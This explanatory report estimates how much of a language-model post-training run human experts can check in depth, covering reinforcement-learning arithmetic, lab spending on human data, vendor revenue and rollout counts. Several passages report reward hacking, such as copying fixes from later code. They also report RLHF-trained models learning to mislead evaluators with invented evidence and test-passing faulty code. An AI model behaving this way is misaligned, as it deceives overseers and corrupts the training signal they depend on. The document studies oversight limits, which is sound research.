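# How much of a post-training run human experts can check in depth

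## What has to be checked in a post-training run, and why is it a budget problem?

A language model first learns from raw text by predicting how each passage continues. Developers then train it further by giving it problems and rewarding its better answers. This second stage is called post-training, and one complete pass through it, ending in a finished model, is a post-training run. Somebody or something has to judge the answers. Experts can judge them carefully, but their time is expensive and a run produces a very large number of answers, so experts check some closely and cheaper judges handle the rest. How many the experts can check depends on the checking budget, the price of an expert hour, how long a careful check takes and the number of answers.

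### The training loop

The checking problem is most severe in reinforcement learning, the kind of post-training in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a loop. The model receives a task, which consists of a problem and a way to judge answers to it. It makes several complete attempts, called rollouts, which differ because the model picks each word partly at random. A grader, which may be a person, a program or another model, gives each rollout a number, called the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-reward rollouts more likely, and the loop repeats with other tasks.

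Fixing a software bug is a typical task. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and startups for the research institute Epoch AI, give the example of a code repository with a failing set of tests. The model edits the code, and the grader runs the tests without human involvement to check whether they pass.

Each task needs several rollouts because a common family of algorithms learns from the differences between them. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* describes the calculation, which subtracts the group's average reward from each rollout's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose eight rollouts attempt the bug, and two pass and earn 1 while six fail and earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success scores about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6, and training shifts the model towards what the two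 successes did. If all eight fail or all eight pass, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Hard tasks therefore need many rollouts. Some of the people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts.

The reward is the algorithm's only information about whether an answer is good, so if the grader accepts a bad answer, training makes similar bad answers more common. Models also find ways to earn a high reward without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. In the bug-fixing case, a model may look up a later version of the repository and copy the fix. The interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important mark of a good task.

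An expert can check the task or an individual rollout, which is one attempt at the task. Checking the task means asking whether the problem is clear and solvable, whether the reference answer is right, and whether the tests or the rubric (a written list of criteria for scoring an answer) reward the right thing. For a rollout, the expert judges whether the attempt deserved its reward. Repairing a task benefits every rollout it produces, but a model may still exploit a sensible-looking grader in a way the task's author never imagined, and somebody has to read the rollout to find that out.

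### Deep checks and quick ratings

Suppose a model is asked to write a legal memo on whether a tenant's objection is formally valid. A German landlord gave the tenant notice on 10 February 2025, and the tenant objected by email ten days later. The model's memo is clear and well organised. It concludes that the objection fails because section 574b of the German Civil Code requires a written document with a handwritten signature. That is the right section, but since 1 January 2025 it has required only "text form", which an email satisfies. The memo relies on the repealed wording, so its conclusion is wrong. The facts come from *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026), which tests language models on 312 questions about German statutes whose answers depend on the date.

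A quick preference rating, in which a person reads two answers side by side and picks the better one, would probably not catch this. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) logged 419 seconds, about seven minutes, for a comparison of two long responses. That is enough time to notice a muddled argument or an unanswered question, but not much time to find out which version of a statute was in force on a given day. A rater who skips that check may well prefer the confident wrong memo to a hesitant right one.

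In a deep check, a qualified person has enough time and the right tools to find errors that a quick reading misses. For legal answers, *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), an evaluation of commercial legal research tools, describes the work as opening the cited sources, reading and understanding them, assessing their authority, and comparing them with the claims they are meant to support. One tool in that evaluation cited a real case that was still good law, but relied on that case's description of an older case, *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the US Supreme Court had overturned. Such errors are harder to spot than an invented case. In *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026) similarly argue that a citation can pass automatic tests of existence and relevance even when the rule behind it is obsolete. They add that model judges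 share the weaknesses of the models they judge, so an expert still needs to confirm high-risk claims.

Such errors get past people at work. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026.

Collecting more quick ratings does not necessarily help, because training can exploit errors the raters share. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models against automatic rewards that imitated human ratings, then gave people three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage or ten minutes to judge a program. Evaluators approved more of the models' answers after training, although the answers were hardly more often correct. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on programming. The models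 had learned, for example, to select or invent supporting evidence and to write faulty programs that still passed the simple tests evaluators tend to write. The models had about seven billion parameters, and the evaluators were mostly freelancers and students, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current systems and senior specialists. The reference answers for the reading questions came from three to five people working without a time limit, which is closer to a deep check.

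### Origins of the problem

The shortage of careful judgment predates today's language models. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) used the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of getting safe behaviour from a system when the true objective is impractical to evaluate often. In the paper's example, an office-cleaning robot's reward would ideally reflect how satisfied the user would be after "a few hours looking at the result in detail". Nobody can spend those hours on every training example, so the developer uses quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible. A robot trained on that check can earn reward by hiding the mess.

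The main proposal for limited oversight in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees its true reward on only a small fraction of episodes (complete attempts at the task). The designers still care about its performance on all of them. The scored episodes might be a random sample, or the agent might request scores where it would learn most. On the other episodes, it would learn from a signal that is easier to obtain, or from a prediction of the reward based on the scored episodes. As a first experiment, the paper suggests a simple control problem, such as balancing a pole on a cart, with the reward visible on a random 10% of episodes.

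A year later, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that a much smaller fraction could be enough. People watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of an agent playing an Atari game or moving a simulated robot, and chose the clip in which better things happened. A reward model, meaning a model trained on human judgments to predict how people would rate an output, learned from these choices and then scored everything the agent did. According to the paper, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. The Atari settings are consistent with this, since 5,500 comparisons of two 25-step clips cover 275,000 of 50 million steps, or 0.55%.

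With 700 comparisons per task, the simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. The Atari results were more mixed, and in *Qbert* the agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level. Checks made before a run cannot fully replace checks made during it. When the researchers collected all the judgments at the start, the agent's behaviour drifted away from the behaviour the reward model had been trained on, and in *Pong* the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them.

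The judges in the 2017 study were mostly contractors without special expertise, and they took three to five seconds per comparison, so the result does not show that experts can oversee a modern run by checking 1% of it. All 5,500 Atari judgments took roughly five hours, which Christiano and colleagues priced at about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for a day of computing. At two hours each, the same judgments would take 11,000 hours.

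### The arithmetic

Four short formulas connect a budget to the share of a run that experts can check:

- H = (money that reaches experts for checking) / (hourly rate)
- number of deep checks = H / h
- checked share of tasks = deep checks / number of tasks
- checked share of rollouts = deep checks / number of rollouts

H stands for checking hours, the expert time available for deep checks in one run. h stands for hours per check, the total expert time that one check takes. For example, if a lawyer spends an hour on a memo, a second lawyer spends half an hour reviewing the verdict, and each spends another quarter of an hour settling a disagreement, h is two hours.

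In a hypothetical run, a developer has $100,000 for checking and pays experts $100 an hour, so H is 1,000 hours. At two hours per check, that buys 500 deep checks. The run has 5,000 tasks, and the model makes 50 rollouts on each, or 250,000 in all. The experts could cover 10% of the tasks if they checked a different task each time, or 0.2% of the rollouts if they checked a different rollout each time.

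Both percentages describe the same 500 checks, and they differ by a factor of 50 because each task has 50 rollouts. That factor depends on the number of rollouts per task, not on the budget, the hourly rate or the length of a check. With eight rollouts per task, as in the bug-fixing example, it would be eight. It can also be larger than 50. *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) assumes 64 rollouts per task in its cost estimate, and *BroRL* (2025) reports gains from raising the number to hundreds. A statement that experts checked "10% of the training data" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies tasks or rollouts.

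The same invented run shows what fuller coverage would cost:

| Coverage | Expert hours | Cost at $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Deep check of 500 items (the budget above) | 1,000 | $100,000 |
| Deep check of every task | 10,000 | $1 million |
| Quick rating of every rollout, in pairs, at 419 seconds a pair | about 14,500 | about $1.45 million |
| Deep check of every rollout | 500,000 | $50 million |

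A developer with a larger budget could plausibly pay for a deep check of every task. Checking every rollout costs 50 times as much, and the cost grows with the number of attempts the model makes. Generating an attempt costs much less than checking it. Erdil and colleagues, whose company sells training tasks, projected rollouts of 500,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) at a market price of $15 per million tokens, or $7.50 per rollout. A two-hour check at $100 an hour costs $200.

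In any estimate of the checked share for a real run, the errors in the inputs multiply. If the money, the hourly rate, the hours per check and the number of tasks could each be half or double the assumed figure, the 10% in the example could be as low as 0.6%, or high enough to cover every task with hours to spare. The money is the easiest input to overstate, because spending on human data, the paid human work that goes into training, also covers writing tasks, model answers and rubrics. If a developer buys that work from an outside company, part of the price is also the company's margin. Only the money left for checking counts toward H.

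## How much do labs spend on human data, and how many expert hours does that buy?

A large AI lab probably spends about $1 billion a year on human data, which would buy about six million hours at the average rate experts earn. Much of that money pays for work other than checking, and the rest is spread across many training runs, so far fewer hours are available for deep checks in one run. A middle estimate is about 180,000 hours, but the plausible range is 14,000 to 1.6 million because no lab has published the least certain inputs to the estimate.

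### Reported budgets

OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion in 2025 on human experts and reinforcement learning (RL) environments, which are simulated workplaces, websites or programs in which a model attempts tasks. It expected this spending to reach $8 billion in 2030. The figures come from The Information's article *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Developing AI 'Co-Workers'*, as relayed by the news site ForkLog. Neither figure separates spending on experts' time from spending on software.

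Anthropic's leaders "have discussed" spending more than $1 billion on training environments over the following year, according to the news digest *Silicon Valley Drives $1B Surge in AI Training Environments*. Dataconomy makes the stronger claim that this is a reported plan.

By contrast, PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* says that OpenAI expected its spending on training data to fall from $500 million "this year" to $200 million a year towards the end of the decade. The article gives OpenAI's 2025 revenue as about $4 billion, but the company's audited accounts, which the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and described in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, show $3.7 billion in 2024 and $13.07 billion in 2025. The forecast therefore almost certainly dates from 2024, and the $1 billion plan is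 newer. If the two cover similar purchases, then within about a year OpenAI went from expecting its data costs to fall to expecting them to grow eightfold.

OpenAI's accounts don't confirm either number, because the figures that Zitron published have no separate line for human data. OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025, including $10.59 billion paid to Microsoft. The other $8.59 billion has to cover researchers' pay and everything else, presumably including human data. A human data bill of $1 billion would be about 5% of that $19.18 billion.

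Chinese labs seem to spend much less, at least with American suppliers. Forbes reported that the six largest together pay US data-labelling firms about $500 million a year, or about $83 million each on average. According to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*, Forbes got the estimate from two entrepreneurs who said they had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. Forbes gave no separate amount for RL environments.

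According to The Verge's *Feeding the machine* (2025), no good statistics exist on spending across the whole industry, but investors and insiders roughly estimate it at over $10 billion in 2025, with about five companies paying the vast majority. On those estimates, the five companies spent nearly $2 billion each on average, about twice OpenAI's reported plan. Yet in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Kourabi and Patel (2026) believe that OpenAI spends more on data than Anthropic and many other labs. Either the $10 billion covers more kinds of data than OpenAI's plan did, or at least one of the figures is wrong.

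### Vendor revenue

Labs buy much of their human data from companies that recruit and pay the experts, so those companies' revenue gives a second measure of the market. Mercor, the best documented of them, had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, according to company financial documents cited in The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. That was 70% more than in all of 2025, which implies about $361 million for that year. About 91% of the half-year's revenue came from companies that build foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT.

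Companies prefer to announce annualised revenue, which is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. When sales are growing fast, this figure is much higher than what customers paid over the past year. In November 2026 Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, announced $250 million in gross sales for the latest month, according to NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each*. That is $3 billion annualised.

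Less is known about Mercor's competitors. The figures for Handshake in The Information's *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* come from two people familiar with the company's finances. The sources for Micro1 are TechCrunch's *AI data startup Micro1 reaches $500M gross run rate* (2026) and a later estimate in *micro1*, a profile by Sacra, a firm that researches private companies.

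| Company | Revenue | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $614 million | First half of 2026 | The Information |
| Mercor | $3 billion | Annualised, November 2026 | NDTV |
| Handshake (AI training only) | Nearly $1 billion | Annualised, 2026 | The Information |
| Micro1 | $500 million | Annualised, August 2026 | TechCrunch |
| Micro1 | $1 billion | Annualised, October 2026 | Sacra |
| Surge AI | $1.2 billion | 2024 | Dataconomy |
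| Surge AI | Close to $1 billion | Annualised, January 2026 | Kourabi and Patel |
| Scale AI (whole company) | $870 million | 2024 | *Feeding the machine* |
| Scale AI (whole company) | Over $1.4 billion | 2024 | Kourabi and Patel |

Scale AI's totals are the hardest to use because they are inconsistent and the company also sells software and works for governments. In late 2025, Scale told The Verge that its data business was generating nine figures of revenue, meaning at least $100 million but less than $1 billion.

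These figures account for only part of the industry estimate. For 2025, Mercor's $361 million, about $1.2 billion for Surge and less than $1 billion for Scale's data business add up to at most $2.6 billion. Handshake and Micro1 were still small for most of that year. If the labs spent $10 billion, the rest must have gone to smaller suppliers, in-house teams and other kinds of data. Adding up revenue can also count the same money twice, because vendors sometimes hire from each other. For example, Mercor moved into AI training after Scale asked it for 1,200 software engineers.

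By autumn 2026 Mercor, Handshake, Micro1 and Surge together had annualised revenue of roughly $6 billion. That revenue came from a handful of large labs and many smaller customers, which is consistent with a large lab spending about $1 billion a year and the biggest buyers possibly spending a good deal more. The calculations below assume $1 billion a year. A lab that spends $3 billion on the same mix of work gets three times the hours.

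### How much of the money reaches experts

Gross revenue is everything customers pay a vendor. Net revenue, as these companies use the term, is what remains after the vendor pays its experts. Sacra's *Mercor* puts the experts' share at 60–70% of gross revenue. The Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi (2026), summarising The Information's article, puts it at about two thirds and reports a gross margin of 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026. Micro1 seems to pay its experts a similar share. Inc. Russia, relaying TechCrunch's report, puts its net revenue at $150–200 million out of $500 million gross, which leaves 60–70% for the experts.

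Mercor also states on its website that it pays experts $4 million a day. This figure dates from July and is consistent with the company's revenue at about that time. It comes to $1.46 billion a year, which is two thirds of about $2.2 billion, and Mercor's annualised gross revenue had reached $2 billion in June. The daily figure can't be applied to the whole first half of 2026, because it follows months of rapid growth. Over those 181 days it would come to $724 million, more than the $614 million that customers paid.

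Earlier figures are also consistent with a 27% margin, which implies that Mercor pays out 73% of its revenue. In October 2025 it was paying out over $1.5 million a day, according to Data Phoenix, or about $548 million a year. That is 72% of the $760 million in annualised revenue that Sacra estimates for the end of 2025.

The figures match less well in November 2026. Two thirds of $250 million a month would be about $5.5 million a day, but the figure on Mercor's front page was still "$4M+". The page may be out of date. Mercor may also be earning more from products that need fewer expert hours, such as the environments it has been selling since it bought the startup Deeptune in July.

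### Converting dollars into hours

Mercor's reported average hourly rate has ranged from $85 to around $125. Data Phoenix reported $85 in October 2025. In September 2026, Mercor's page for experts gave $111, according to *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* on the Swedish business site Dagens PS. That month, Foody told Fast Company that the average was around $125. By mid-November, Mercor's front page gave an "average contracted rate" of $90. These averages may be calculated differently. One that weights every contract equally will differ from one that gives more weight to people who work long hours.

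Of $1 billion in spending, the vendor keeps a third and experts receive $667 million. At $111 an hour, that pays for 6.0 million hours of work, which about 3,000 people could supply in a year by working 2,000 hours each. Including the vendor's share, each hour costs the lab about $167.

Specialists can cost several times as much as ordinary AI trainers, who earn about $31 an hour on average. Dagens PS found that Mercor's advertisements offered doctors $110–250 an hour, lawyers $60–150 and finance experts $60–180. In October 2026 recruiters were advertising up to $400 an hour for attorneys, $170 for condensed-matter physicists and up to $120 for software engineers, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). An earlier Bloomberg report, summarised in Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*, found Surge offering as much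 as $1,000 an hour to startup chief executives and venture capital partners.

| Hourly rate | Whose rate it is | Hours from $1 billion, if two thirds reaches them |
|---|---|---|
| $31 | Average AI trainer, all fields | 21.5 million |
| $90 | Mercor average, November 2026 | 7.4 million |
| $111 | Mercor average, September 2026 | 6.0 million |
| $170 | Condensed-matter physicist | 3.9 million |
| $250 | Top of Mercor's range for doctors | 2.7 million |
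| $400 | Highest advertised rate for attorneys | 1.7 million |

The bottom rows show rates for particular skills, and a lab is unlikely to pay those rates across its whole budget. At Labelbox, another supplier of experts, about 20% of contractors earned over $90 an hour and nearly 10% earned over $120, according to ForkLog. But the average rate can overstate how many hours a lab can buy when the work needs a senior specialist. Experienced attorneys may charge $400 an hour to check legal memos, so the money spent on them would buy about a quarter of the hours that the average rate suggests.

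The supply of experts is also a limit, so a lab could not quickly buy six million hours of scarce specialists' time with an extra $1 billion. Foody said that labs want three to four times as much expert work as Mercor can supply. In the first half of 2026, two thirds of Mercor's revenue paid for roughly four million hours across all its customers, at around $100 an hour. Many of the experts work only a few hours a week. In October 2025 Mercor had more than 30,000 contractors, and paying them $1.5 million a day at $85 an hour works out at about four hours a week each.

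Hiring experts directly would buy more hours for the same money. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI is building its own human-data team, partly to avoid vendors' margins. If all $1 billion went to experts at $111 an hour, it would buy nine million hours, but the lab would also have to pay for the recruiting and management that vendors do now.

### Human data compared with computing

How easily a lab could pay for more checking depends partly on how much it spends on human data compared with computing. Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, estimated that data labelling cost 3.1 times as much as computing in 2024. They calculated the cost of data by adding up the estimated revenues of major labelling companies, such as Scale, Surge, Mercor and Labelbox. They calculated the cost of computing by adding up the publicly reported training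 costs of leading models released that year, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B.

The two sums cover different things. Vendors' revenue includes a full year of work for every customer, including experiments, evaluations and, in Scale's case, business unrelated to language models. It excludes in-house teams and any vendors not on the list, so it could also be too low. The computing costs cover only each model's final training run.

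Final runs are a small part of what labs spend on computing for research. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared the total research computing bills of OpenAI and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai with the estimated cost of training the models they released. They took the totals for MiniMax and Z.ai from stock market filings, and estimated the cost of each final run from the number of operations, the speed of the chips, how fully the developer used them and the hourly price of renting them. Final runs accounted for 9.6% of the spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research.

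If the developers in Zhu and Kang's comparison divided their spending as OpenAI did, counting all their research computing would lower the ratio from 3.1 to about 0.3. The ratio appears even lower in OpenAI's 2025 figures. The $1 billion OpenAI planned to spend on experts and environments is less than a tenth of the $10.59 billion it paid Microsoft for research and development, which Zitron believes was most likely the cost of training models.

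Zhu and Kang also calculated that data costs grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, and noted that much of this came from Mercor's rise from almost nothing. The figure is hard to believe as a measure of growth in the whole market. Scale and Surge alone took in about $2 billion in 2024, so 88-fold growth would imply a market of around $23 million in 2023, when Scale was already a major company.

Zhu and Kang's two case studies assume that human labelling costs $100 per sample. MiniMax trained its M1 model with reinforcement learning on about 140,000 samples, using about $500,000 of computing. Human labelling would have cost $14 million, or 28 times as much as the computing. SkyRL-SQL, a small model that writes database queries, used $360 of computing and 600 samples, which would cost $60,000 to label. Zhu and Kang point out that even at $10 per sample, the data would cost more than the computing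 in both cases.

However, neither calculation shows what the developer paid. At $167 per expert hour, $100 buys 36 minutes, which is too little for a difficult legal task and far too much for a task that a program extracts from public code. DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks taken from GitHub, according to Kourabi and Patel, who describe automated methods for producing such tasks. Each one may take almost no expert time to produce.

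Zhu and Kang's estimate supports a narrower claim, that a year's human data can cost more than the computing for final training runs. But human data appears to cost less than all research computing, so a large lab that wanted more checking could probably afford it.

### From a year's budget to the checks in one run

The budget buys six million hours only if all of it pays for experts' time, and some of it buys software. Copies of websites for training agents often cost about $20,000 each, and Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI has bought hundreds. Even 300 would cost only $6 million, less than 1% of a $1 billion budget. More elaborate environments, such as working imitations of Slack or Salesforce, probably cost more. Judging by the sum that Anthropic's leaders discussed, environments alone could use up a budget of this size. Some of that money would go to doctors, lawyers and finance professionals,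 who help write and grade the tasks inside the environments.

Each dollar spent on ready-made data buys even fewer expert hours. Vendors can sell the same dataset to several customers, and Micro1's gross margin on such products is 80–90%, according to Inc. Russia's account of the TechCrunch report. At most a fifth of the price pays for producing the data, compared with the two thirds that reaches experts in custom work.

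Experts also spend much of their time writing. Contractors design tasks, write example solutions and specify what the reward should measure, but they grade the model's answers only "in some cases", according to Kourabi and Patel. Rubrics take up a lot of this time. People who work on them told The Verge that it is not unusual to spend ten hours or more on a single rubric, and people in the data industry said that labs order tens to hundreds of thousands of rubrics per training run. At ten hours each, 20,000 rubrics would take 200,000 hours, and 300,000 would take three million, half of what $1 billion buys. The figures for hours per rubric and rubrics ordered both come from an industry that sells rubrics, and many rubrics surely take less time. Some of the hours spent refining rubrics also count as checking the task.

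Another part of the spending on human data goes to evaluations, which measure what a finished or half-finished model can do. Foody (2026) presents them as a main line of business alongside post-training in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, his announcement of Mercor's latest funding round. An expert who grades test answers may find serious errors, but those grades correct the rewards in a training run only if the developer uses them to do so.

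The remainder supports more than one run. No lab has published how it divides its human data between final and experimental runs. Denain and Wu found that roughly 10–23% of computing went to final runs, but this is only weak evidence of how human data is divided, because the figures cover all of training, including the first stage on raw text, and all the models a company released in the period. Labs can also reuse human data, unlike computing. A task that experts have checked once can serve in dozens of experiments and again in next year's model. Checks on individual rollouts carry over less well, because a new model makes new attempts and may find new ways to cheat.

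The table below applies these deductions to a lab's budget of $1 billion a year. Each row after the first reduces the budget, and the last row gives H, the checking hours for one run.

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly human-data budget | $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | Reported plan |
| Part that buys custom expert work | 40% | 60% | 80% | Assumed |
| Part of that which reaches experts | 60% | 67% | 73% | Reported for Mercor |
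| Hourly rate | $170 | $111 | $90 | Reported |
| Part of the hours spent on deep checks for training | 10% | 25% | 50% | Assumed |
| Part of those hours that serves one run | 10% | 20% | 50% | Assumed, with computing as a hint |
| **Checking hours for one run (H)** | **14,000** | **180,000** | **1.6 million** | |

The high estimate is about 115 times the low one. The three assumed shares account for a factor of 50, and the reported inputs (the hourly rate and the part that reaches experts) account for only 2.3.

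Under the middle assumptions, a Chinese lab spending $83 million a year with American vendors gets about 15,000 hours per run. Individual agreements between labs and smaller data startups range from hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars, according to The Information's *The Enigma of the Data Labeling Startup Explosion*, and at some labs individual teams or researchers negotiate their own. A team that spends $1 million entirely on checking at Mercor's average rate gets about 6,000 hours.

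## How many samples does reinforcement learning use?

DeepSeek, MiniMax and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) each trained a reasoning model on roughly 100,000 to 170,000 distinct tasks. The number of rollouts is much larger and varies more. The best-documented large run, for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, used about 5.3 million rollouts, while some runs that train agents use fewer than 150,000. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not usually publish these counts for their leading models, but a plausible range for a large run today is about 0.8 to 32 million rollouts.

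### Why one task needs many rollouts

Most of the runs described below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close relative of it. The older standard method, PPO, which OpenAI used for InstructGPT in 2022, usually trains a second model about as large as the first to predict how much reward an attempt will earn. GRPO replaces the second model with the group average described earlier. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that this saves memory and computing. With GRPO, however, the model learns nothing from a single attempt at a task.

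For a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the relative score of rollout i, called its advantage, is:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Suppose a model writes four versions of a legal memo, and a grader with a ten-point rubric gives them 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.22, so the advantages are about +1.3, +0.4, −0.4 and −1.3. Training makes the first two memos more likely and the last two less likely. The third memo becomes less likely even though it met half the criteria, because it scored below the mean.

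Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences. If the four memos had scored 0.62, 0.61, 0.59 and 0.58, their advantages would be about +1.3, +0.6, −0.6 and −1.3, nearly as large as before, although the scores barely differ. Some developers therefore only subtract the mean. Ai2 did this in *Olmo 3* (2025) because the division gives extra weight to tasks that are too easy or too hard. Mehta and Chen (2026) also left out the division in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*.

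When the reward is pass or fail, a group of G attempts is useful only if it contains at least one pass and one fail. If the attempts are independent and each passes with probability p, the chance of this is 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G. The table shows how quickly this chance rises with G.

| Chance that one attempt passes | 4 rollouts | 16 rollouts | 64 rollouts | 128 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 15% | 47% | 72% |
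| 5% | 19% | 56% | 96% | Over 99% |
| 50% | 88% | Over 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

Larger groups can also make training more stable. *Tmax* (2026), which trains models to work in a command-line terminal, compared making eight attempts at each of 32 tasks with making 32 attempts at each of eight tasks. Both use 256 rollouts per step (one update of the model's parameters). The larger groups limited the collapses in reward that occurred in early experiments. They also cover a quarter as many tasks with the same number of rollouts, so an expert has fewer tasks to check.

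Developers generate many more rollouts than they train on. Before training the smaller Olmo 3 model, Ai2 generated eight rollouts per prompt and removed prompts that the model passed more than 62.5% of the time. If it did this for every prompt in the final set of 104,869, the filtering took at least 839,000 rollouts. During training, Ai2 also discarded groups in which every rollout got the same reward, and kept generating until it had a full batch without them. Discarded rollouts don't change the model, so checking them matters less, but they include any group in which every rollout cheated successfully.

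### DeepSeek-R1-Zero, step by step

DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, without first imitating worked solutions. Programs graded its attempts by comparing the final answer with a reference answer or running the code against tests, and by checking the format. The settings in *DeepSeek-R1* give the total number of rollouts:

- 32 questions per step × 16 rollouts per question = 512 rollouts per step
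- 512 rollouts per step × 10,400 steps = 5,324,800 rollouts

The paper uses "rollout" differently, to mean a round of generation that produces 8,192 outputs. DeepSeek split each round into 16 batches of 512 and updated the model once on each batch. The 10,400 steps therefore needed 650 rounds, and 650 × 8,192 is again 5,324,800 outputs. Multiplying 8,192 by the number of steps would give 85 million, which is 16 times too many.

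The number of distinct questions is less certain. The run's 10,400 steps could include 332,800 questions, counting repeats. DeepSeek describes this as 1.6 passes through the data, which implies about 208,000 different questions. But its list of training data has only about 80,000 reasoning questions: 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in coding, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic. An accompanying description mentions another 8,000 bug-fixing problems, which still leaves about 120,000 questions unaccounted for. The list may describe the data for the later DeepSeek-R1 model rather than for this run.

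Each question received about 26 rollouts on average over the run if there were 208,000 questions, or about 67 if there were 80,000. The uncertainty about the number of questions changes the share of tasks checked by a factor of 2.6, but not the share of rollouts checked.

DeepSeek put the cost of the run at $202,000, based on 101,000 hours on GPUs (the chips that train the model) at $2 an hour. That is about four cents per rollout. A two-hour expert check of one rollout, at $100 an hour, would cost $200, or roughly 5,000 times as much as the rollout itself.

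The released model, DeepSeek-R1, went through two further stages of reinforcement learning, with some supervised training before and between them. The second stage lasted 1,700 steps, or 870,400 rollouts if the batch size stayed the same. DeepSeek added preference-based rewards only in the last 400 steps, or about 205,000 rollouts, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. Training R1 took 41,000 GPU hours, about two fifths of the time for R1-Zero. If rollouts took about as much GPU time in both runs, R1 used roughly two million rollouts.

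### Other published runs

Only some reports give all the numbers needed to calculate the total number of rollouts. Ai2's *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) set a maximum of 100,000 rollouts for a model with seven billion parameters and 200,000 for one with 13 billion. In *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026), a small language model simulated the software that an agent had to use, and 200 steps of training took 25,600 rollouts. The largest recent total comes from a secondary source, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which says that Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super generated 1.2 million rollouts in 21 environment configurations. The configurations covered mathematics, coding, tool use and conversation.

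| Run | Tasks per step × rollouts per task × steps | Total rollouts | Longest rollout allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated tool use | 16 × 8 × 200 | 25,600 | 16,384 tokens |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion parameters | Total reported directly | Up to 100,000 | 2,048 tokens |
| *Tmax*, standard settings | 8 × 32 × 500 | 128,000 | 65,536 tokens |
| OLMo 2, 13 billion parameters | Total reported directly | Up to 200,000 | 2,048 tokens |
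| DeepSeek-R1, second stage | 32 × 16 × 1,700 (batch size assumed) | 870,400 | 32,768 tokens (assumed) |
| Nemotron 3 Super | Total reported by a secondary source | 1.2 million | Varies by environment |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 32 × 16 × 10,400 | 5.3 million | 65,536 tokens |

Task sets vary less in size. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) lists nearly 50,000 mathematics problems, about 53,000 logic puzzles, 30,000 programming problems and several thousand software engineering tasks. These add up to roughly the 140,000 samples that Zhu and Kang used in their cost comparison. MiniMax also trained on 25,000 general tasks, such as creative writing and questions whose correct answers can take many forms. These are all counts of tasks, so the number of rollouts must be much higher.

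| Model | Tasks that programs grade | Tasks that other models grade | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80,000 | 66,000 | 146,000 |
| MiniMax-M1 | About 140,000 | 25,000 | About 165,000 |
| Olmo 3 Think | 83,482 | 21,387 | 104,869 |

DeepSeek's total could be about 20,000 higher, because its list may leave out the extra bug-fixing problems and 12,000 harmlessness questions mentioned in its description. In all three cases, programs grade more than half of the tasks and models grade the rest. No person scores each rollout, though people may have written the original problems or helped train the graders.

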